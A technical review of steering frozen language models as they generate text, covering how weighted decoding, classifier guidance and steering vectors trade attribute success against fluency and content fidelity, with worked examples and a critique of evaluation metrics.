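# Attribute control and content fidelity when a frozen language model is steered as it writes

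## Steering a frozen model as it writes, and how losses of content are measured

Controllable text generation is the branch of natural language processing that tries to make a language model write text with a chosen property, or *attribute*. The text might be a cheerful review, a formal letter, a story about sport or a funny photo caption. In their survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) list two requirements for such text. It must show the attribute, and it must stay fluent, helpful and varied. These requirements can conflict, because steering hard toward cheerfulness may leave little of the intended content.

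Some methods train the attribute into the model. Others use a *frozen model*, whose weights (the numbers set during training) don't change, and steer it only while it produces text. Much of the early work used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Recent tests tend to use somewhat larger open models, such as Google's Gemma-2 with 2 or 9 billion weights.

### From scores to text

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. A selection rule then picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole text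 is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Selection rules differ in how much they leave to chance. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts as it writes and returns the one with the highest total probability, which works well for translation and summaries. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such rules, notes that both tend to produce repetitive text in open-ended writing. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the k most likely tokens (top-k) or all but the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total (top-p). The temperature setting makes the draw more or less random.

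The effect of steering depends on the decoding rule. Raising a word's probability from 1% to 20% may change nothing under greedy search, but under sampling the word will appear about one time in five. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one changed word can change the rest of the text, even if the steering then stops.

### Intervening without touching the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the wanted attribute. Prompting changes only the input, for instance by adding an instruction to write cheerfully. Steering changes the computation at each step of generation, either in the final token scores or in the layers before them, and leaves the weights and usually the prompt unchanged.

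The main attraction of steering is that users can continuously adjust the strength of a behaviour. Prompting has no explicit mechanism for this, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026). In steering, a number called the *control strength* multiplies the push. Users of PPLM, an early steering system presented in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), can set this number to zero to get the original model's fluency back.

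Anything that supplies the push is a *control signal*. It can enter in several places:

- A word list: K2T ("Keyword to Text") raises the scores of tokens according to how close they lie in meaning to *control words* that the user supplies.
- A classifier: FUDGE uses a separate model to predict whether the growing text will have the attribute, and shifts the token scores to match.
- A second language model: DExperts raises tokens that a model fine-tuned on wanted text finds likely and lowers those that a model fine-tuned on unwanted text finds likely.
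- An image-text score: CLIP-Guided Decoding steers toward text that CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, places close to the image.
- Internal activations: a *steering vector* w, multiplied by a strength α, joins the list of numbers h that a layer of the network produces for each token, so that the next layer receives h + αw.

Only the language model is frozen. The classifier must be trained, and the vector may need training too. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, computes one kind of vector by averaging the model's activations over texts that show a concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not, using 144 examples per concept in total.

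*Weighted decoding* steers a model by adding a weighted signal to the model's own token scores. Suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary has written "The soup was" and gives "cold" a score of 2, "good" a score of 1 and "blue" a score of −2. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. If a control signal for positive sentiment then adds 2 to the score of "good", the probability of "good" rises to 73% and that of "cold" drops to 27%, even though the score of "cold" hasn't changed. If the soup was in fact cold, the most likely sentence now praises the soup and leaves that fact out.

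### Attribute success, fluency and content fidelity

A steered text can succeed or fail in three separate ways. *Attribute success* is whether the text has the wanted property. *Fluency* is whether it reads as natural and grammatical, whatever it is about. *Content fidelity* is whether it keeps to what it should be about.

Suppose a model is steered toward positive sentiment as it continues the prompt "The footbridge on Mill Lane will close on Monday because". It might write, "engineers found rust in two supports, but happily the repair should take only a week." Or it might write, "every day is a wonderful chance to smile, and our lovely town is full of people who make life a joy." The second continuation is more positive but no longer mentions the footbridge. A sentiment classifier would very likely score it higher, and a grammar check would find no errors. The loss shows up only when someone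 checks whether the continuation is still about the footbridge.

What fidelity requires depends on what the text has to keep:

- With a *prompt*, the writer has wide freedom, and a thousand continuations about the footbridge would do.
- With a *source text*, as in summarising or in rewriting a letter more politely, nearly every statement is fixed in advance, so a single altered date is a loss.
- With an *image*, the text may choose what to mention, but it must not describe a dog that the photograph does not contain.

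Attribute and content are harder to separate when the attribute is a subject. AxBench tests whether steering can make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to general instructions that may be unrelated to it. Steering can only succeed if part of the answer is about the bridge, so the relevant loss is how far the response fails to answer the instruction.

Studies often measure only two of the three results, and their labels make the omission hard to notice. "Relevance" is the most misleading label because its meaning varies between papers. In the human evaluation for *Air-Decoding* (2023), a steering method for GPT-2-era models, a relevance score of 5 means a perfect match with the desired attribute. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024) uses the word similarly, for success with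 a combination of attributes. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024), however, relevance means how well a response fits its question, which is content fidelity.

Other labels are just as unreliable. The "overall quality" score in *Efficient and Training-Free Control of Language Generation* (2022) drops when a text is very repetitive, goes completely off topic or makes obvious common-sense errors, so a low score could mean any of these. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) has a language model rate the coherence of outputs from "incomprehensible" to "excellent" and presents the result as a measure of semantic preservation. The cheerful text about Mill Lane could score well on that scale, at least if the rater looked only at the output.

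Two further works belong in the comparison. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, strengthen a model's attention to a short control text placed before the prompt. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, rerun twelve systems on shared data. The table sets out which names stand for which result; SteerScope is the evaluation suite from *Does Steering Break Your Model?*

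| Study | Attribute success | Fluency | Fidelity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, AxBench | concept score | fluency score | instruct score |
| Yang and colleagues, SteerScope | Concept Expression | Fluency | Instruction Relevance |
| Yang and colleagues, LaPA², human ratings | attribute relevance | fluency | topicality |
| *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, human ratings | relevance | fluency | none |
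| Lorandi and Belz | control effectiveness | a score based on token probabilities | none |

Because of the gap in the last row, a system that ignored its prompts altogether could still do well in that comparison if its texts were varied, fluent and of the right sentiment or topic.

### What each measure detects and misses

**Classifier accuracy** is the share of texts that an automatic classifier gives the wanted label. It measures only attribute success, and the classifier's mistakes affect the score. The sentiment classifier in *Attribute Alignment* (2021), for example, correctly labelled 88.51% of the film reviews in its own test set. Lorandi and Belz average three classifiers for this reason. A classifier that steers the text should not also grade it, because the steering may only have found words that classifier responds to.

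When a model is steered toward several attributes, average accuracy can overstate how many texts have all of them. If 80% of texts are positive and 80% are about sport, the average accuracy is 80%, but the share of texts that are both could be as low as 60%. A similar problem arises with control words, because it is far easier to make at least one of the words appear than all of them.

**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a language model, usually a different one from the model that wrote it. It is the inverse of the probability per token, averaged geometrically over the text:

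perplexity = (1/p(x₁) · 1/p(x₂ | x₁) · … · 1/p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁))^(1/n)

If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Researchers usually read lower values as more fluent. Perplexity picks up broken grammar and out-of-place words, but it barely measures content. When the calculation includes the prompt, as in *Attribute Alignment*, an abrupt change of subject raises perplexity at the point where it happens, but the smooth sentences that follow soon dilute the effect. Perplexity can also be high for good but unusual writing and low for dull repetition. SLOR, the fluency score that Lorandi and Belz prefer, corrects for the first fault by subtracting the part of a text's log-probability that comes from its words being rare.

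**Distinct-n** is the number of different word sequences of length n divided by the total number of such sequences. "Good food good food" contains two different words out of four, so its distinct-1 is 0.5. Low values indicate repetition, but a text that never repeats itself can still be about the wrong thing. The PPLM experiments pool all the samples for an attribute before counting, which makes distinct-n an indirect check on content. A system that answers every prompt with the same praise of smiling would get a low value even if no single text repeats itself. Values also depend on length, so they are comparable only between samples of similar length. In the LaPA² experiments, Air-Decoding's distinct-1 on sentiment falls from 0.12 at 64 tokens to 0.04 at 512.

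**BLEU** compares a text with one or more reference texts, typically human-written, and gives the share of its word sequences that also occur in them. It comes from machine translation, and it suits tasks with a source text or an image better than free continuation, where no reference can cover all the acceptable answers. BLEU measures shared wording, which can differ from shared meaning. Against the reference "The soup was cold", the sentence "The soup was hot" shares three words of four despite contradicting it, and "Dinner's broth had lost its heat" shares none despite a similar meaning. This biases BLEU against steering for style, because changing the style changes the wording. A humorous version that keeps every fact will lose overlap with a plain reference.

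**CIDEr** also counts overlap, usually between an image caption and several reference captions, but it gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in the collection. Sharing "accordion" with the references raises the score more than sharing "a man with", so CIDEr tracks content more closely than BLEU does. A true detail that no reference caption mentions still adds nothing to the score.

**CLIP score** needs no reference captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, and the score is the similarity between them. A low score can indicate that a caption has drifted from the picture. Because the score is a single number for the whole text, it can't be used to identify which detail is wrong, and a caption with the right objects in the wrong relation may still score well. If CLIP also supplied the control signal, a high score mainly shows that the steering worked as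 designed, and fidelity needs separate evidence.

**Human relevance ratings** can measure content directly. LaPA² rates topicality from 1 (incoherent with the prompt) to 5 (strongly correlated with it throughout). Three annotators rated 100 samples per task, giving 300 ratings for each quality. The paper's automatic measures cover attribute accuracy or toxicity, perplexity and distinct-n, so its only direct evidence about content comes from these ratings and similar ones from a language model. Some studies have people compare two texts instead of scoring each alone. With either method, the result depends on how the question is worded, and samples are usually small enough that modest losses can go undetected.

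**Ratings by a model acting as judge** replace the annotators with a language model and a written scoring guide. AxBench uses separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. In SteerScope, a 0 for the instruction means the response is unrelated to it, a 1 means a minimal or indirect relation, and a 2 means a clear and direct one. Such a scale will detect the missing footbridge but probably not a wrong closing date, because the text would still be clearly about the closure. When a single request asks for all the marks, as in LaPA², the judge's impression of one quality may also affect its other marks. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a separate request for each mark and tells the judge to ignore grammar and logic when looking for the concept.

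Wu and colleagues combine their marks by the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), where C, I and F are the marks for concept, instruction and fluency; if any mark is zero, so is the result. This is a sensible way to keep high marks for some qualities from making up for a low mark on another. The second Mill Lane text, with marks of perhaps 2, 0 and 2, gets 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. But marks of 2, 1 and 2 and marks of 2, 2 and 1 both give 1.5, so the combined figure doesn't show whether the text lost its subject or its grammar. *Steerable by Design* (2026) keeps the concept mark separate and uses the other two to measure the harm done by steering, but its main comparison combines those two by the harmonic mean as well. The instruction mark alone is the one to use for judging content fidelity.

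### Strength and number

Content loss must also be measured against a baseline, because even an unsteered model departs from its prompts. SteerScope subtracts the steered model's score from the same model's score at steering strength zero on the same prompts, so a positive difference means that steering caused a loss of content.

To find how strong a single control signal can be before content suffers, one can raise its strength and measure attribute success, fluency and fidelity separately. Results at a single hand-picked setting are of little use for this because they give only one point on a curve. Strength values also aren't comparable between methods. In the LaPA² experiments, Air-Decoding runs at a strength of 140 for sentiment, while PREADD, which compares the model's predictions with and without an added instruction, runs at 1.

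A different kind of experiment tests how many control signals a text can follow at once. It adds control words, classifiers or steering vectors one at a time and counts the texts that satisfy all of them while staying on subject. Ten weak signals can add up to a stronger total push than one strong signal, or they can partly cancel. Unless the experiment tracks the total strength, a loss of fidelity after the tenth signal might come from that strength or from incompatible requirements.

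## Theory: why stronger control can displace content

Most ways of steering a frozen model approximate the same probability calculation. That calculation shows how content can disappear even when the classifier and the language model both work perfectly.

### Conditioning a model on an attribute

Let P(x) be the probability that the frozen model writes the text x in reply to some prompt, and P(a | x) the probability, according to a classifier, that x has the attribute a. The probability of both together is P(x) · P(a | x). It is also P(a) · P(x | a), where P(a) is the share of all the model's texts that have the attribute. Setting the two products equal gives Bayes' rule:

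P(x | a) = P(x) · P(a | x) / P(a)

P(a) is the same for every text, so we can drop it and write the rule as P(x | a) ∝ P(x) · P(a | x), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Rejection sampling is a slow but exact way to sample from this distribution. It lets the model write as usual and keeps each text with probability P(a | x). Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, mention this method but don't use it because it can be very inefficient. It is still the easiest way to understand the goal of steering. A perfect classifier would give 1 to every text with the attribute and 0 to every other text, so the kept texts would be the model's own output restricted to the attribute, in their original proportions to one another.

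The control strength λ enters as an exponent:

P_λ(x) ∝ P(x) · P(a | x)^λ

In logarithms, this is log P(x) + λ · log P(a | x) plus a constant, the same sum that weighted decoding uses, but applied to whole texts. Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule. With a perfect classifier, raising λ above 1 changes nothing, because every score is 0 or 1 and stays the same when raised to a higher power. Real classifiers mostly give scores in between, so a λ above 1 goes beyond conditioning and favours the texts the classifier is surest about over others that also have the attribute. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) use an exponent above 1 and call it a heuristic, while Yang and Klein keep theirs at 1 because any other value departs from Bayes' rule.

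### How the subject disappears

Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations of the footbridge prompt, and 80% of them are about the footbridge. News of a closure rarely sounds cheerful, so the classifier gives each on-topic text a score of 0.1 for "positive" and each off-topic text 0.6. A text must pass one random check at λ = 1, two at λ = 2 and three at λ = 3, and its score is its chance of passing each check.

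| λ | On-topic texts left | Off-topic texts left | On-topic share | Average score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 43.2 | about 2% | 0.59 |

Each extra unit of λ divides the ratio of on-topic to off-topic texts by six, because 0.6 is six times 0.1. The average attribute score rises by less each time. Going from λ = 2 to λ = 3 adds only 0.04 to the score but removes more than four fifths of the remaining on-topic share.

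Exact conditioning produces the drop from 80% to 40%, because this model's positive texts are mostly about other things. The drop is therefore not an error. Someone who wants positive text about the footbridge has steered toward only one of the two properties they want. The further drop from 40% to 2% occurs because the classifier is uncertain. If a perfect classifier labeled one in ten on-topic texts and six in ten off-topic texts positive, the on-topic share would be 40% at every strength above zero.

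No content is lost when attribute and subject are independent. If on-topic and off-topic texts have the same spread of scores, each check removes the same proportion of both groups and the on-topic share stays at 80%. Equal average scores do not guarantee this. Suppose every on-topic text scores 0.3, while half of the off-topic texts score 0.6 and the other half 0. Both groups average 0.3, and at λ = 1 the on-topic share is still 80%. It falls to 67% at λ = 2 and 50% at λ = 3, because high strengths favour whichever group contains the highest-scoring texts. A signal that does not affect content at low strength can therefore displace it at a higher one.

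Whether steering helps depends on how much the on-topic texts vary in score. In the table they all score 0.1, so steering can't favor the cheerful ones. If the score is the chance that a text counts as positive, the share of texts that are both positive and on topic falls from 8% to 4% to 1% as λ goes from 0 to 2. If some texts about the footbridge scored higher, that share could rise before it fell.

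Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this pattern for methods that draw several finished texts and favor those that score high on an imperfect measure. They list four courses that true quality can take as selection gets stricter: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their theorem allows at most one turning point. This seems to require true quality to be a fairly simple function of the score, since there could be several turning points if quality rose and fell repeatedly near the top of the scale.

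### Many weak signals or one strong one

With several control signals, the formula multiplies the original probability by each signal's score. If k signals have identical scores and a weight of 1, the product of their scores is P(a | x)^k, the same as for one signal with λ = k. Three copies of the sentiment classifier would therefore leave about 2% of texts on topic, as one copy at strength 3 does. Classifiers for "cheerful", "friendly" and "optimistic" probably overlap enough to behave somewhat like copies of one classifier.

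Yang and Klein combine predictors by adding their log-probabilities. They assume the attributes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the text is known, the presence of one attribute gives no further information about the presence of another. Under that assumption, the product of the predictors' probabilities is the probability that the text has all the attributes. When the predictors' signals overlap, the assumption fails and the product counts the same evidence several times.

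Signals unrelated to the topic, by contrast, leave the on-topic share unchanged. Suppose a formality classifier gives 0.5 to every text. Adding it to the sentiment classifier halves both the on-topic and off-topic groups, so the on-topic share stays at 40%. Ten such signals, if they are also independent of one another, leave one text in 1,024, and 40% of the remaining texts are still on topic. Exact conditioning therefore loses no further content, but any approximate method has to find a much rarer kind of text. An extra signal can also restore content. A relevance classifier that gave 0.9 to on-topic texts and 0.1 to the rest would multiply the ratio of on-topic to off-topic texts by nine and raise the on-topic share from 40% to 86%.

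When signals conflict, they partly cancel. If the sentiment classifier is combined with its exact opposite, a text with score s gets a weight of s · (1 − s). The on-topic share is then 60%, higher than with the positive signal alone. But s · (1 − s) is largest at 0.5, so the pair favours texts that are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, and raising the weight on each signal to 3 cuts the on-topic share to 17%. Less extreme conflicts are common. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of texts that are both political and non-toxic, two properties that tend not to occur together, and combines them by multiplying their probabilities. Steering vectors combine inside the network, where the angles between them also matter.

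### Judging a text before it is finished

A steered model doesn't write a thousand texts and discard most of them. It picks one token at a time, and Bayes' rule applies at each step:

P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(next token | text so far) · P(a | text so far and next token)

The last factor, which Weng and colleagues call the expected attribute probability, is the average score of the finished text over all the model's possible continuations, weighted by how likely each one is. It is hard to compute because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible continuations of just two tokens.

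Every practical method estimates this average. FUDGE trains its classifier on unfinished texts labelled with the attribute of the finished version. Other methods sample a few continuations and score those, which is slow and unreliable for rare attributes. TRACE, by Weng and colleagues, replaces the language model's continuations with those of a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text that allows the average to be computed exactly. The approximation comes from using this substitute model and a simple classifier that gives each token its own weight.

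Errors in the classifier's estimate can make steering remove content that exact conditioning would have kept. Suppose the model is being steered toward positive sentiment and has written "engineers found rust in two supports". The classifier may give this a low score because it is bad news, although the sentence could well go on to promise a quick repair. Steering would then push the model toward another subject before it mentioned the repair.

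Perfect estimates solve the problem only at λ = 1. There, the scaling factor at each step equals the expected attribute probability of the text so far. When multiplied over all the steps, these factors cancel, leaving P(a | x) / P(a), as in Bayes' rule. At λ = 2 they no longer cancel. Steering whole texts then requires the average of the squared final scores, whereas steering token by token uses the square of their average.

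The footbridge example shows how token-by-token steering can differ from whole-text steering. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin with "engineers found rust" or "our town has many lovely walks". The rust opening leads half the time to a quick repair, with a final score of 0.8, and half the time to a long closure, with a score of 0. The walks opening always leads to a score of 0.4. Both openings average 0.4, so token-by-token steering at λ = 2 leaves each at 50%. Whole-text steering depends instead on the average of the squared scores, which is 0.32 for rust and 0.16 for walks, so it would start with rust 67% of the time. Token-by-token steering therefore loses content in this example, but it would keep more content than whole-text steering if the two openings' scores were swapped.

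*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the same mismatch occurs in low-temperature sampling, which raises each token's probability to a power. This favours tokens with several moderately likely continuations, whereas raising the probability of whole texts to the same power favours tokens with a few very likely ones. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a small example with a two-token vocabulary, two-token answers and an exponent of 2. Answers that begin with the token whose continuation is less predictable get 31% of the probability under token-level sharpening and 21% under whole-text sharpening.

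Strict format rules cause a related distortion. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that blocking invalid tokens one step at a time distorts the model's distribution. Suppose a model writes two-letter strings of A and B at random, and a rule forbids only AB. The three valid strings should each have a probability of one third, but step-by-step blocking gives AA a half and BA and BB a quarter each, because a first A leaves only one way to continue. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), blocking divides the probability of a valid text at each step by the total probability of the allowed tokens, so the distortion builds up along the text. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves that, for at least one language model, the gap between step-by-step and whole-text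 rescaling grows in proportion to the maximum length. These results concern hard rules and the discarding of unlikely tokens, but weighted decoding also rescales at every step, so its distortion should be able to build up further in long texts.

Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which combines a model's predictions with and without the wanted label and is implicitly meant to sample from the same weighted distribution, P(x) · P(a | x)^λ. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reviews several results showing that it does not. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses generators that start from blanks and fill them in, and shows that stronger guidance moves probability away from outcomes the wanted class shares with other classes and toward outcomes only it has. Cheerful and gloomy texts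 about the footbridge share the plain facts, so if language models behaved similarly, those facts would be lost first. This is an analogy, which the paper did not test.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

Steering can also start from an explicit compromise. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, choose the next-token distribution that maximises

λ · A − D

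A is the expected gain in reward. To compute it, they give each possible next token a value V, the average reward of the finished text if the unsteered model wrote the rest. A is the average V under the steered distribution minus the average V under the original one. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the original:

D = Σ π(z) · log(π(z) / p(z))

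The sum is over all tokens z, where π denotes the steered probabilities and p the original ones. D is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

Exactly one distribution provably maximises the objective: π(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(λV(z)). Weighted decoding, which adds λV to the model's own token scores, therefore gives the best available trade-off between reward and drift at that step, provided that V is accurate. Any positive strength λ causes some drift unless every token has the same value. Rewards for several attributes can be added together, each with its own weight.

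Mudgal and colleagues use the KL divergence over whole responses as a stand-in for damage to the model's abilities, and they look only at values below 10, because steered models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that. This limit is a weak guard on content, because the divergence measures distance from what the model usually writes, and off-topic text may not be far from that. In the footbridge table, the divergence from the original model is 0.38 at λ = 1, 1.15 at λ = 2 and 1.49 at λ = 3, where 98% of the texts are off topic. It cannot exceed log(1/0.2) = 1.61 in that example, however strong the steering, because the original model already goes off topic 20% of the time. Even if the original model went off topic only once in a thousand texts, complete loss of the subject would produce a divergence of only log(1,000), or about 6.9.

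The objective also strikes its compromise separately at each token. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best compromise over whole texts needs a different value, the average of e^(λ · reward) over the continuations, converted back with a logarithm. In its counterexample, the model chooses between two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1, while the right earns 1 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing, so its average is 0.05. As the strength grows, controlled decoding settles on the left branch and earns 0.1, while the whole-text optimum settles on the path in the right branch that earns 1. If the original model rarely goes left, controlled decoding also drifts further from it, despite earning less.

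Zhou and colleagues' tests also show that two methods can reach nearly the same reward with very different amounts of drift. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 2024 model Llama 3 8B solved 77.8% with controlled decoding at a KL divergence of 6.39, and 78.4% with Q♯ at 2.65. When they raised the strength further, the divergence under controlled decoding rose sharply and accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model. Maths is a special case, though, because a correct answer is necessarily on topic.

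### What a steering vector does to the next token

A steering vector acts inside the network and uses no classifier during generation, so Bayes' rule doesn't obviously apply to it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) finds that, in a simplified model, adding the vector has an effect very similar to applying Bayes' rule. The paper studies vectors computed as in AxBench, by subtracting one average activation from another.

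Their assumptions are strict. The vocabulary divides into separate, equal-sized groups, one for each concept, such as lowercase and uppercase letters, and all the tokens in a context come from a single group. A token's probability depends only on whether it belongs to the same group as the context, and is higher if it does. The model has one freely adjustable list of numbers per context and a linear step that turns this list into token scores, and it has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The authors acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match neat sets of words.

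Under these assumptions, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The token's log-odds, M(z), is its average log-probability after contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability after contexts without it. This is again weighted decoding, with M as the control signal.

For example, suppose a model has written "The soup was" and steering pushes it toward praise. Let M be −1 for "cold", 1 for "good" and 2 for "delicious".

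| α | cold | good | delicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 1 | 21% | 60% | 18% |
| 2 | 3% | 54% | 44% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The probability of "good" rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, even though it is a word of praise. A token gains probability only while its M is above the current average, and that average rises as steering shifts probability toward high-M tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise to a single peak and then decline, with tokens of the target concept peaking at higher strengths than the others. The exceptions are target tokens with the very highest M, which keep rising, and off-target tokens with the very lowest, which keep falling. The model therefore has many suitable words to choose from at moderate strength but only a few at high strength.

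For whole concepts, the probability of the target follows an S-shaped curve as α increases. A concept that contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M loses all its probability in the limit. The paper's commentary describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but the formula gives a drop equal to the entire original probability. The subject of the prompt will often be such a concept, in which case strong steering removes it completely in the simplified model.

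The third result concerns cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to real text, which is the logarithm of perplexity. When the steering strength α is near zero, cross-entropy increases by about ½ · Var(M) · α², where Var(M) is the variance of M over the likely next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model's cross-entropy is already at its minimum. Very small strengths therefore barely raise it, but doubling a small strength quadruples the increase. The increase is also larger when the vector affects the likely next tokens very differently.

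Two other accounts agree that weak steering changes a concept's log-odds roughly linearly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering as a change in the model's belief about which concept applies, and derives that each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the concept's log-odds. This matches the footbridge table, where each unit of λ divides the odds of staying on topic by the same factor. In *Why Steering Works* (2026), the relation is roughly linear near zero but breaks down at higher strengths, once the steered activations leave the range the network normally produces.

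Real transformers rescale their activations before computing token scores, a step that the simplified model leaves out. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as a result, the token scores of a steered transformer approach a limit as α grows. This limit depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt. At that limit, every prompt leads to the same next-token probabilities, so the output cannot reflect the prompt's content.

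They tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a small GPT to models with several billion weights, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. Most of the tokens they tracked did rise and fall in probability, and a few came to dominate. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words for "medical" included "cardiovascular" and "patients", whatever the prompt was about. To measure how often the concept appeared, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge them. Plotted against strength, this frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but for some layers and concepts it did not, because punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the output degenerated. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths.

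The theory matches the shape of the measured curves. However, when the vector acted on a middle layer, the tokens that came to dominate were generally not those with the highest M. The theory therefore predicts that a few tokens will take over but doesn't reliably identify which ones. Cross-entropy on web text is also an indirect measure of fidelity, because it measures how well the steered model predicts ordinary writing rather than whether its own writing answers the prompt.

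### The strength at which text fails

None of these results predicts the control strength at which a real text will lose its subject. In the footbridge example, that strength depends on how the classifier scores on-topic and off-topic texts, and learning this for a real prompt requires generating texts and checking them. For steering vectors, the scale of α is also arbitrary, because doubling the vector's length halves the α needed for the same effect.

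Token probabilities also peak at different steering strengths in different contexts, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too high for the next. The formulas of Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe only a single next token after a fixed context. Over a whole text, small shifts can accumulate, or the model may return to the subject.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing the steering strength in two steps. The user first finds the largest strength before the output visibly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take almost all the probability or the prompt stops making a difference. Below that strength, the user picks the setting that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the loss of quality, such as the rise in cross-entropy, within a chosen limit. Both steps require measurements on the model being steered, and a limit on cross-entropy would still need a separate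 check that the text is about the footbridge.

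## Experiments that raise the weight of a classifier

PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, four methods from 2019 to 2021, implemented the formula P(x) · P(a | x)^λ. All four were mainly used to steer versions of GPT-2, and they differ most in how they estimate whether a text will have the attribute. Each original paper measured attribute success and fluency, but only Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also asked people whether the continuations fitted their prompts.

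### How the four methods produce their signal

PPLM steers GPT-2 by changing the numbers that each layer stores for every token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. PPLM first runs the model as usual and has a small classifier estimate the probability of the attribute. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored numbers would raise that probability fastest, and moves the numbers one step that way. After 3 to 10 such steps, the model computes the next token from the altered numbers. The step size sets the strength of the steering. A penalty on KL divergence and a final blend with the original token probabilities keep the text close to what GPT-2 would have written. The classifier can be a single trained layer or a word list. With a word list, the score is the log of the total probability the model assigns to the listed words as the next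 token.

GeDi uses a second, smaller language model that writes differently depending on a code at the start of its input, such as "positive" or "negative". It runs this model on the text so far with each code, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the class probability, which is the probability that the text would match the desired code after adding a given token. If the text so far fits both codes equally well and "delicious" is three times as likely under the positive code, adding "delicious" gives a 0.75 probability that the text is positive, while a neutral word would leave it at 0.5. GeDi raises the class probability to a power ω, multiplies the result by the main model's probability for the token, and filters out many tokens with low class probabilities.

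Krause and colleagues set ω to 30 in most of their experiments. With the figures above, that would favour "delicious" over a neutral word by a factor of nearly 200,000. But GeDi first divides the log-probabilities by the length of the text, which weakens the effect of each new token. If the scale that GeDi learns in training were 1, the factor at the thirtieth token would be only about 1.7.

FUDGE trains its classifier on every prefix of each labelled text. During generation, the classifier scores the text so far with each of the model's 200 most likely next tokens added, and FUDGE multiplies each score by the model's probability for that token. Yang and Klein leave the classifier's weight at 1 for formality but need a strength setting, λ, for topics. Their topic predictor estimates the probability that each of the N words in a topic list will appear later in the text, and FUDGE sums the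 log-probabilities for all N words and multiplies the sum by λ/N. They set λ to 4, roughly the number of listed words that should appear.

In DExperts, the model fine-tuned on wanted text is the expert and the one fine-tuned on unwanted text is the anti-expert. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores that the main model, the expert and the anti-expert give a token, the steered score is

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

If the expert scores "delicious" at 3 and the anti-expert scores it at 1, then with α = 2 the word's score rises by 4. Before this step, the program discards tokens to which the main model gives a low probability, so the experts can only adjust the scores of words that already suit the context.

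| Method | Control signal | Number that sets the strength | Original setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | gradient of a classifier or word list | step size | 0.01 for topics, 0.03 for sentiment |
| GeDi | one model under two opposite codes | exponent ω | 30 |
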